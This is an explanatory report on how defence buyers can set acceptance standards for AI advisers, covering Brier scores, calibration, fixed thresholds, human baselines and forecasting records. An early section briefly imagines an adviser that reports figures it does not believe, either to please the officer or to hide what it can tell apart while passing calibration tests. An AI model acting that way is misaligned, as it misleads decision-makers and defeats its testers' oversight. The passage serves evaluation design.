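# Fixed Thresholds, Human Baselines and Incumbent Comparisons as Acceptance Standards for Military AI Advisers

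## What is being accepted, and how it is measured

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives assessments, forecasts or options to a human decision-maker. Armed forces now buy such systems, and before one goes into service, somebody has to judge whether its output is good enough to rely on. An acceptance standard is the rule for making that judgement from test results. A defence buyer can set one of three kinds: the system must meet a fixed numerical threshold, perform at least as well as human analysts, or improve on whatever the staff use now.

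An adviser may tell a staff officer that there is an 80 per cent probability of an attack within a week, and the officer may move units or cancel leave because of it. Months earlier, the buyer had to decide whether such figures deserve that much weight, and the outcome of one week cannot settle that question. If the attack comes, 80 per cent looks good, but so would 60 or 99. If it does not, the adviser may still be sound, because one in five of its 80 per cent forecasts should fail. The buyer is accepting or rejecting a way of producing statements, which can be tested only on a batch of statements with known outcomes.

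### Four properties that come apart

"Good enough" conflates several properties. Honesty is saying what one believes, even if it is wrong. Accuracy is closeness to the truth; for yes-or-no calls, it is the share that are right. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities given to claims and how often those claims prove true, so that about eighty of a hundred claims given 80 per cent prove true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

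Suppose attacks occur in 30 per cent of weeks in a border sector. An adviser that reports a 30 per cent chance of attack every Monday has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and an officer using it learns nothing new after the first week. Another adviser reports 60 per cent before every week with an attack and 40 per cent before every quiet week. It has perfect discrimination but poor calibration, because an attack follows every 60 per cent forecast and none of the 40 per cent forecasts.

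Honesty can also vary independently of the other three. An adviser working from an outdated satellite image may estimate an 80 per cent chance of attack, report that figure and be wrong, which makes it honest but inaccurate. Another may estimate 30 per cent but report 80 because the officer's question suggested a high figure. That report is dishonest, but it will look accurate if the attack comes. The hardest case for a tester is an adviser that can tell dangerous weeks from quiet ones but reports 30 per cent every week. If attacks occur in 30 per cent of weeks, its record shows perfect calibration even though none of its reports matches its own estimate. A calibration test cannot detect this. Testers need to compare the system's reports with separate evidence of what it takes to be true, which forecast scoring does not provide.

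### The Brier score

The usual single number for probability statements takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and an adviser that was certain and wrong every time would score 1. The 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the attack comes and 0.64 if it does not.

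Because the gap is squared, an adviser gets its best expected score by stating its actual estimate. Let that estimate be *p* and the stated figure be *f*. By the adviser's own estimate, its expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The second term is the penalty for misstating the estimate, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. With an actual estimate of 80 per cent, stating 80 gives an expected score of 0.16, stating 100 gives 0.20, and stating 50 gives 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". A system tuned to do well on it gains nothing by misreporting its estimates, though a good score does not prove that the system is honest.

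The score has a drawback, which is that it mixes the forecaster's skill with the uncertainty of the questions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, dealt with this in the standard way, by splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + miscalibration

Outcome variance is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the share of all the events that happened. It depends on the questions alone. For the other two terms, the tester sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability, so that all the 80s sit together and all the 20s sit together. Each group *k* has Nₖ forecasts, a stated probability fₖ and an observed frequency ōₖ. Then:

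Discrimination = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

The score falls as discrimination increases, which is how much the frequency of events differs between groups. It rises with miscalibration, which is how far the stated figures are from the observed frequencies.

For example, the border sector sees three attacks over ten weeks. An alarmist adviser forecasts an 80 per cent chance of attack for five of the weeks, including all three with attacks, and a 20 per cent chance for the other five. The three hits add 0.04 each to its score, the two false alarms 0.64 each and the five quiet weeks 0.04 each. The total is 1.60, or 0.16 per forecast.

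The score of 0.16 equals the outcome variance minus discrimination plus miscalibration. Attacks came in 0.3 of the weeks, so the outcome variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The observed frequency was 0.6 in the weeks forecast at 80% and zero in those forecast at 20%. Each lies 0.3 from the overall rate, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Each forecast is 0.2 too high, so miscalibration is 0.2² = 0.04. Together, these give 0.21 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.16. The table compares this adviser with the two from the earlier examples over the same ten weeks.

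| Adviser | Forecasts | Outcome variance | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 80% for five weeks (three attacks), 20% for five (none) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Flat | 30% for all ten weeks | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Timid | 60% for the three attack weeks, 40% for the seven quiet ones | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The alarmist and timid advisers tie on the Brier score, but the timid one is more useful to the officer. Once the staff learn that its 60 means an attack and its 40 means none, they can turn its output into perfect forecasts. Correcting the alarmist adviser's 80s to 60 and its 20s to zero can lower its score only to 0.12, because it gave the same forecast for the two false alarms as for the three attacks. The flat adviser scores best on miscalibration alone, so a buyer who required only that an adviser be "well calibrated"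 would have to accept it.

An adviser is overconfident when it states more certainty than its accuracy warrants, and underconfident when it states less. The alarmist adviser is overconfident in its 80% forecasts and underconfident in its 20% forecasts. Both errors overstate the chance of an attack, but they would cancel to zero in the signed index that Mandel and Barnes also used, which averages overconfidence and underconfidence across all forecasts.

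Ten forecasts are far too few to judge an adviser. Even if an adviser were perfectly calibrated, three or fewer of five forecasts made at 80 per cent would come true about one time in four. The study by Mandel and Barnes used 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports by a strategic intelligence unit. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074, though one unit's record may not represent analysts in general.

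### Three rules with the same parts

An acceptance standard needs a metric, a question set, a comparator and a margin. Let B be the adviser's Brier score on an agreed question set. The three standards then differ only in the value B is compared with.

| Standard | Comparator | Margin | Accept if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | No other performer; the rule names a number, T | Already inside T | B ≤ T |
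| Human baseline | H, the score of a stated group of people on the same questions | d, the largest shortfall that still counts as "no worse" (the non-inferiority margin) | B ≤ H + d |
| Incumbent comparison | I, the score of the tool, earlier model or working procedure that the adviser would replace | m, the smallest gain that justifies the change | B ≤ I − m |

These rules can give different results for the same adviser. The alarmist adviser scored 0.16, so a fixed threshold of 0.15 rejects it. If human analysts scored 0.14 on the same ten weeks and the buyer tolerates a shortfall of 0.03, the human baseline accepts it. If the incumbent is a spreadsheet that reports the historical attack rate, it scores 0.21, the same as the flat adviser, and a buyer who requires a gain of 0.04 also accepts the alarmist adviser. The test results are the same in every case. The decision depends on T, d and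 m, which no test can determine because they are judgements about how much error the organisation will tolerate.

An adviser's score depends more on the choice of questions than it may appear. In a sector where attacks come one week in twenty, an adviser that always reports 5 per cent scores 0.0475 without distinguishing between weeks with and without attacks, so it would easily meet a threshold of 0.15. The questions must also have clear answers. About a fifth of the numeric forecasts that Mandel and Barnes collected had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the report had not defined the event precisely enough. Roughly 16 per cent of forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of numbers. None of the three rules can be applied to an adviser that writes this way until somebody makes it give figures. The rules as written also apply to average scores, which can hide a rare and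 terrible failure.

### Where US defence testing stands

American defence testers are used to fixed thresholds. The master plan for testing an Air Force system contains thresholds, objectives and evaluation criteria, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The study also concluded that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI.

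The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued in December 2024, sets out the Pentagon's main rules for operational testing of AI, meaning tests under realistic conditions of use. Programmes define the required performance metrics while they manage requirements, ahead of operational testing. Testers keep an independent test dataset that developers never see, and it must include conditions unlike those in the training data. The manual therefore requires a metric and a question set but does not specify a comparator.

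The metrics it names are accuracy, precision (the share of warnings that were right) and recall (the share of real events that drew a warning). None of them uses the stated probability. If every forecast above 50 per cent counts as a warning, the alarmist adviser has 80 per cent accuracy, 60 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall. If its 80 per cent forecasts are raised to 99 and its 20 per cent forecasts lowered to 1, all three figures stay the same, but the Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.20. A buyer who looked only at the three metrics would miss the added overconfidence. Programmes must also explain how they will derive further metrics to suit the mission, so they may add a calibration measure, but they are not required to.

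The manual does not cover most of the advisers now on offer, because it does not apply to generative AI, the class that includes large language models. The Department of Defense wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and promised an update once procedures for other kinds of AI mature. Test plans must still allow for "hallucinations", the invented content that language models are known to produce. The department's companion volume on testing during development, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), also leaves generative AI to future releases.

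The exclusion still appears to stand in late 2026, though the public evidence is thin. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry dates from April 2026, shows no change to the manual's parent instruction since December 2024, but it does not track the manual itself.

The Pentagon is already using generative AI, though the rules for it are not yet in place. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their most advanced models on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). By July GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose generative AI service, had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

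Policy on honesty has moved faster than policy on testing. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made model objectivity a primary criterion for procurement, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. In October a Pentagon memorandum gave buyers templates for carrying out a presidential order that requires language models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The memorandum relies on vendors' documentation and contract wording, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), which mentions no score that a model must reach. Without such a score, the requirement is hard to fail, because an adviser that attached "this is uncertain" to every forecast would arguably satisfy the clause on uncertainty without helping the officer judge which forecasts are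 more reliable.

It is also unclear how far these duties reach. The White House guidance to federal agencies on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), has an exception for models on national security systems (Crowell, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). An adviser on a classified network would probably fall under that exception.

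Congress has ordered something closer to an acceptance standard. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025) requires the Pentagon to form a team under its chief AI officer and write a common assessment framework by June 2027. The framework must contain performance standards and testing procedures, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. It may be short of staff to do so. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The statute does not specify whether the performance standards should be fixed thresholds,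 human baselines or comparisons with the system already in use.

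## Fixed numerical thresholds

Defence buyers set fixed numerical requirements for most of what they order. In American practice, a requirement often has both a threshold, the least the buyer will accept, and an objective, the level the buyer hopes for. A radar might have to detect a given aircraft at 100 kilometres, with 140 as the objective. Programme offices call the most important requirements "key performance parameters". In the Air Force, as the National Academies describe it, developmental testers check a system against its contract and these parameters. Operational testers then check the parameters again in realistic conditions, and a system that fails goes back for more work. A requirement for an AI adviser could take the same form, with a Brier score of no more than 0.15 as the threshold and 0.10 as the objective.

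The National Academies also concluded that this procedure has worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI. A deployed model needs retesting and retraining as conditions change, and a single pass mark at the end of development does not provide for this.

The radar's 100-kilometre threshold can be derived from a practical need, for example the time a missile battery needs to get ready. The basis for 0.15 is harder to identify. A buyer can calculate the number from the harm wrong decisions would cause, copy it from someone else's rule, or base it on the scores of systems already on sale.

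### Working the number out from costs

Suppose that moving units out of the border sector costs C, and that if an attack comes, having moved them averts a loss L. An officer who puts the probability of attack at *p* pays C for certain by moving and expects to lose pL by staying. Moving is cheaper when pL is greater than C, that is, when

p > C/L

If moving costs 3 million and an attack would cause a loss of 10 million, the officer should move whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 30 per cent. The adviser's figure affects the decision only by being above or below that threshold. If it gives a probability of 80 per cent and attacks follow 60 per cent of the time, the figure is 20 points too high, but the officer moves either way and the error causes no loss.

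Miscalibration does harm only when the stated figure and the true frequency, *q*, lie on opposite sides of C/L. The officer then makes the dearer choice, and the avoidable loss is the gap between the two expected costs:

|qL − C| = L × |q − C/L|

So a 20-point error can matter only if the true frequency is within 20 points of C/L, and the resulting loss is at most 20 per cent of L.

The alarmist adviser from the earlier example shows how much the cost of miscalibration depends on the use. Attacks followed 60 per cent of its 80 per cent forecasts and none of its 20 per cent forecasts, so its miscalibration is 0.04 regardless of what moving costs. Suppose an attack costs 10 million (L) if the officer stays. If moving costs 3 million (C), the miscalibration costs nothing, because the officer makes the same decisions as with calibrated forecasts. If moving costs 7 million, the officer moves on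 every 80 per cent forecast, although staying would cost 6 million on average, and so wastes an average of 1 million in half the weeks. If moving costs only 1 million, the officer also moves on every 20 per cent forecast and wastes 1 million each time, because no attack follows.

A buyer who knows the one decision an adviser will serve can therefore apply the requirement to the range of forecasts that affects that decision. For example, the buyer could require that events forecast at between 20 and 40 per cent occur at a rate within five percentage points of the forecast. If L is 10 million, this limits the avoidable loss from miscalibration to half a million per decision in that range.

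Most advisers will serve many officers whose costs differ, and for these advisers the Brier score can be converted into a monetary loss. The conversion assumes that C/L is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it compares an officer who follows the adviser's stated probability, *f*, with one who has perfect foresight. If the attack comes, the officer following the adviser will have failed to move whenever C/L is above *f*, and loses L − C more than necessary. Averaged over all values of C/L, this avoidable loss is (1 − *f*)²/2 as a share of L. If no attack comes, the officer will have moved needlessly whenever C/L is below *f*, and the average waste is *f*²/2. Both results are half the squared error that the Brier score averages. A threshold of 0.10 therefore permits an average avoidable loss of 5 per cent of L per decision, and a buyer who knows what share of L is tolerable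 can double it to get T.

The weak point is the assumption that values of C/L are evenly spread. In warning work, L is often much larger than C, so the values cluster near zero, and an overall Brier score gives little information about the forecasts that matter most there. Someone also has to estimate L, which may include lives and the chance of a wider war. The arithmetic is exact, but the threshold depends on that estimate. If a buyer doubles it, a given tolerable loss becomes half as large a share of L, and the threshold halves too.

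### Copying the number

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) looked at how regulators in other industries set limits on risk. Some had asked what risks people already accept, for example by driving. Few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis, and most appeared to have copied limits from other industries or countries.

Fixed thresholds have the advantage of being definite. In American aviation, failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, so a buyer can find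 a precedent for almost any number.

A Brier score depends on the questions being forecast. It would therefore be a mistake to copy the obvious precedent into a contract for an AI adviser, namely the score of 0.074 that Mandel and Barnes found for an intelligence unit's forecasts.

### The same number on easy and hard questions

Like the flat adviser, any adviser that always states the base rate (how often the event occurs) gets a score equal to the outcome variance, which is 0.09 where the event occurs 10 per cent of the time and 0.25 where it occurs half the time. It therefore meets a threshold of 0.10 in a quiet sector, but not in one where the event occurs half the time.

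Suppose a sector is attacked in half of all weeks, and a perfectly calibrated adviser always puts the chance of an attack at either 85 or 15 per cent. It correctly predicts whether an attack will occur 85 per cent of the time, which would be remarkable in intelligence work, but its score of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 fails the threshold.

| Share of events that occur | Score for stating the base rate | Cut needed to reach 0.10 |
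|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | None |
| 10% | 0.09 | None |
| 20% | 0.16 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 52% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 60% |

One repair is to apply the requirement to the last column and demand, for example, a 50 per cent cut. The unit that Mandel and Barnes studied cut 0.240 to 0.074, or 69 per cent. Forecasters call this measure a skill score. It transfers better from one question set to another, but imperfectly, because two sets with the same base rate can still differ in difficulty. An invasion by troops who have already massed is easier to forecast than a coup planned by four colonels. The requirement is also no longer quite a fixed threshold, because it compares the adviser with another performer, though a very weak one.

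Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to resolve. They dropped 13 after an audit. The model's average stated chance of solving each of the other 87 was 61.7 per cent, but it solved nine (10.3 per cent). Its Brier score was 0.351. If it had said 10 per cent for every problem, it would have scored about 0.09 and met a threshold of 0.10 without distinguishing the problems it could solve from those it couldn't.

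The model had some ability to tell which problems it would solve. Given one problem it solved and one it did not, it had assigned the solved one the higher probability about 71 per cent of the time. Splitting the score into outcome variance, discrimination and miscalibration, using the results for each band of probabilities, gives roughly 0.09 − 0.01 + 0.27, so miscalibration accounts for most of it. The study's design contributed to the miscalibration, because the model kept only problems it rated at 50 per cent or more and so could not give a low probability even where one was right. A buyer would still have been correct to reject these forecasts as probabilities, but accepting the model that always said 10 per cent would have been a mistake.

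Scores also depend on working conditions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six leading models answered 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with those files buried among others. Accuracy fell for all six, and Google's model dropped from 85.2 to 67.5 per cent. All six would meet an 80 per cent threshold in the first condition, but only Zhipu's would in the second. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because an audit found some of the study's conclusions sensitive to how the grader marked answers. Sánchez plans to extend the test to defence staff work, where evidence is buried in much the same way. If a contract sets an accuracy threshold without specifying which files the model will be given, the vendor can choose the easier condition.

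### What current models score

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on calibration. Fifteen models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and stated the probability that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Guessing at random among four options and stating a probability of 25 per cent would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

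A threshold of 0.10 would have rejected every model, the best two by 0.003. With only 200 questions, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is plausible for such scores, the standard error of the average is 0.014. A model would then have to score about 0.077 on the test before the buyer could be 95 per cent confident that its true score was below 0.10. The contract has to specify whether the buyer or the seller bears that uncertainty. Requiring 0.077 protects the buyer but will sometimes reject a good system, while accepting any test score under 0.10 favours the seller and will sometimes admit a system that falls short of the standard.

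The event being predicted in this test is whether the model's own answer is correct, so the outcome variance differs between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 per cent of the time and could have scored 0.143 by stating 83 per cent confidence in every answer. A model that was right half the time would have scored 0.25 by stating 50 per cent confidence every time. A threshold on this kind of score therefore rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and a buyer who wants to assess calibration alone should ask for the miscalibration term.

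A buyer cannot assume that a newer model or a higher reasoning setting will give better results. Flash-Lite was among the newest Google models in the test and did worse than the generation before it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its low reasoning setting, 0.117 on standard and 0.121 on high, so a requirement has to specify the reasoning setting too.

Stated confidence can also be almost useless for comparing models. On a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran alongside the document test, OpenAI's and Google's models gave nearly the same average confidence, 97.9 and 97.8, but OpenAI's was right 97.1 per cent of the time and Google's 84.3 per cent.

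A separate measure, confident error, is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, reports wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right. The lowest rate on its late-2026 listing is 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 46. That implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, or nearly 70 per cent of the questions it did not get right.

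If a buyer set the limit for confident error at 10 per cent, Argon would pass, but Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the best net score of any model at 54, would fail with a rate of 11 per cent. A model that declined every question would also pass, with a rate of zero. A limit on confident error therefore also needs a minimum for useful answers, for the same reason that a limit on miscalibration needs a minimum for discrimination.

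### How quickly a number goes stale

A threshold based on the best systems on sale is achievable, but it may be outdated within months. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, illustrates how quickly AI systems improve. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported low accuracy and poor calibration from the best models of the time.

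| Date | Best reported score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8.3% | OpenAI o1 |
| August 2025 | 25.3% | GPT-5 |
| January 2026 | 38.3% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| February 2026 | 48.4% | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| November 2026 | 74.2% (with tools) | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The figures for early 2025 and February 2026 are from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the August figure is from the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and the January figure is from the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). The latest is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The scores rise steeply, though they are not perfectly comparable. Fable 5.2 could use tools, and the starting point was artificially low because the organisers took only questions that had stumped several leading models.

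If a buyer in August 2025 had set a threshold of 25 per cent and an objective of 50 per cent, all four models for which Anthropic lists a score would have exceeded the objective by November 2026. The lowest score was 57.2 per cent, so neither number could have helped the buyer choose between the models. The best score on this exam nearly doubled from August 2025 to February 2026, a slightly shorter period than the seven months between the Pentagon's deadlines for its assessment framework and for the assessments themselves.

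Calibration has improved more slowly than accuracy. Scale AI measures it as the typical gap, in percentage points, between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. At launch the gaps were generally above 80, with accuracy below 10 per cent. GPT-5 had reduced the gap to 50 by August 2025. The encyclopaedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale AI's list of 18 February 2026, shows Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the most accurate model, with 45.9 per cent accuracy and a gap of 50. The leading model's accuracy had risen considerably, but its calibration had not improved. On this evidence a fixed threshold for accuracy becomes outdated faster than one for calibration, though two dates are too few to establish a trend.

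A fixed threshold also depends on a benchmark that may contain errors or be revised. The same entry cites an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30 per cent of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If so, a threshold near the top of the scale would partly reward models for matching wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero when it launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The best score is now 54, although the company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores without any model getting worse. That revision changed what a threshold such as "at least 40 on AA-Omniscience" requires.

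Developers also tune their systems to published tests, which the University of Sydney article compares to cramming for an exam. The Pentagon's manual requires an independent dataset, which is a sensible defence against this.

None of this affects a threshold derived from costs. If an avoidable loss of 5 per cent of L is tolerable, it remains tolerable when every vendor can do better. The threshold no longer helps to rank the bidders, but it still marks the point below which the adviser does too much damage. It needs revising when the costs change, for instance because the units have become harder to move.

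### The argument over fixed limits

Developers of the most advanced AI models must similarly decide how dangerous a model they are willing to release. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold caps the likelihood and severity of harm, such as the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for extra safeguards, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon. Because risk thresholds are more principled but capability thresholds are easier to test, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define acceptable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

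The same two steps apply to an adviser. The tolerable avoidable loss serves as the risk threshold, the Brier score serves as the capability threshold, and the cost calculation links the two.

Some of their arguments in favour carry over directly. A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to look at its results and decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and a programme office under pressure to field a system faces the same temptation. Regulators who set a limit need not prescribe how to meet it, so developers can look for cheaper methods. In a procurement, a fixed number also lets vendors know what to build towards, and every bidder has to meet the same standard on the same questions. The standard also stays the same where human performance is weak. If analysts are poor at some type of question, an equally poor adviser can meet a human baseline, even though a wrong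 call does the same harm whoever makes it.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably, they write, and a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Choosing the limit also requires hard value judgements, including what a life is worth. The estimation problem is smaller for a defence buyer, because an adviser can make hundreds of forecasts, many of which resolve quickly, so testers can measure its score directly. But the harm from a surprise attack is still about as hard to estimate as the harm from an AI-assisted attack.

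Later work has mostly urged developers to be more explicit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that developers should first state the level of risk they commit not to exceed, and that regulators should set that level. It found no developer that had stated one explicitly and proposed, as a start, describing harmful scenarios in words and assigning them numerical probabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that thresholds should include a margin of safety for uncertain estimates, much like requiring 0.077 to be confident of 0.10.

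Progress since then looks slight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance and called the developer's references to "acceptable" risk "vague and discretionary". In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still include setting criteria and accepting risk among the stages they examine for unresolved problems.

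Experts agree more on what makes a good threshold than on how to set one. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Participants generally wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and that have a stated justification, but they reached no consensus on what should justify any particular threshold. The objection that thresholds are arbitrary is most damaging here, because a buyer who cannot show where a threshold of 0.10 came from cannot answer it.

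Even a well-founded number can produce a bad decision. With a threshold of 0.15, the buyer must reject the alarmist adviser even if the officers then have to keep using the spreadsheet, which scores much worse. Other industries reduce this problem by using two limits. In the usual arrangement, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, a risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, a risk below the lower limit needs no further work, and the operator may proceed with a risk between the two after reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. Defence requirements already contain two numbers that could serve as these limits, the threshold and the objective. But if the method now in use also falls short of the threshold, two limits do not help, and the buyer has to know how well the present staff perform.

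## How well calibrated human analysts are, and how that changes

Few defence buyers could say how accurate their own analysts are. Mandel and Irwin (2021), reviewing about ten years of Canadian research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track it. A buyer who wants a human baseline has to test the staff or use a figure from one of the few published studies, whose average Brier scores run from 0.07 to 0.38 (lower is better). Answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25, so some of the groups studied did far better than that and others did worse.

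### Forecasts that went through review

The best score, 0.074, comes from the Canadian unit that Mandel and Barnes studied. Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote the forecasts between 2005 and 2011 for a secretariat that serves the Privy Council Office. They gave each forecast one of nine probabilities, from 0 to 10 out of 10. A manager reviewed each forecast, and colleagues and other officials usually commented on the draft. Two experts from outside the unit later judged whether the events had happened. They agreed on 90 per cent of a sample of 50 forecasts that both coded.

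In 94 per cent of the forecasts, the analysts gave a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened, or 50 per cent or below to one that did not. Few forecasts fell between 40 and 60 per cent, so the analysts did not achieve this by hedging. Senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Things they called likely happened more often than they said, and things they called unlikely happened less often, by 7.6 percentage points on average. The median shortfall was larger on hard questions (10.6 points) than on easy ones (4.4), although people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains it. Analysts have to defend their assessments to managers and sceptical readers, and they were also more cautious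 on the issues that mattered most to policy makers. This is plausible, but the study could not test it because it did not vary accountability.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts and again found that analysts were well calibrated, discriminated well and were underconfident. They also tested whether the analysts had picked easy topics. Accuracy was as good among the reports' key judgements as among the rest, and discrimination was worse among near-certain forecasts, which ought to be the easiest, than among the others.

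Neither check rules out an effect of wording on discrimination. Suppose an analyst covers 20 borders, attacks occur on 10 per cent of them, and the analyst puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent every time. The Brier score is 0.09 and discrimination is zero. Now suppose the analyst rewords half the forecasts as "there will be no attack" and gives each of those a 90 per cent probability. The Brier score is still 0.09, but the outcome variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and discrimination rises from zero to 0.16. The analyst now appears to be telling events apart, but has only predicted that nothing will change, with the same 90 per cent confidence for every border.

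The Canadian forecasts mixed both kinds of wording. The data file that Mandel and Barnes released lists each forecast's probability, outcome and rated difficulty but apparently not its text, so outsiders cannot tell how much the mixed wording contributed to the unit's discrimination, or to the 69 per cent cut in the Brier score that made the unit look so skilful. A buyer comparing people with an adviser on such measures should word every question in the same direction, for example by always asking whether something will change.

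Review does not guarantee accuracy either. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines nearly 200 judgements about whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons, made between 1957 and 1966 in National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments of the US intelligence community. Close to 80 per cent were correct, but accuracy differed greatly between the early and later years. According to the counts in Miller's online appendix, only six of the 14 claims treated as certain in 1957 and 1958 proved true, compared with 29 of 31 between 1960 and 1966. Brier scores calculated from the appendix's counts are about 0.38 for the early period and 0.12 for the later one.

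The American record is better in another count. According to an article on the political science site Good Authority, British and US estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong half the time. The two counts may cover different periods and kinds of claim. Still, matching "our analysts" would be a much higher standard for a buyer in London than for one on the Continent.

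### Quick answers from officials

The largest study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found much worse performance. It used 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials at four defence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. About three-quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In surveys between 2015 and 2023, each official judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

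When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they answered 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their mean Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question. Sixteen per cent scored worse than random guessing would on average.

The participants had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, since the statements they gave high probabilities were true more often than those they gave low ones. But their overconfidence cancelled the value of this ability. Only 57 per cent of the statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true. An answer of 90 for these statements scores about 0.35 on average, which is worse than the 0.25 or so that an answer of 57 would have scored. Nearly every participant (96 per cent) would have scored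 better by moving every answer closer to 50.

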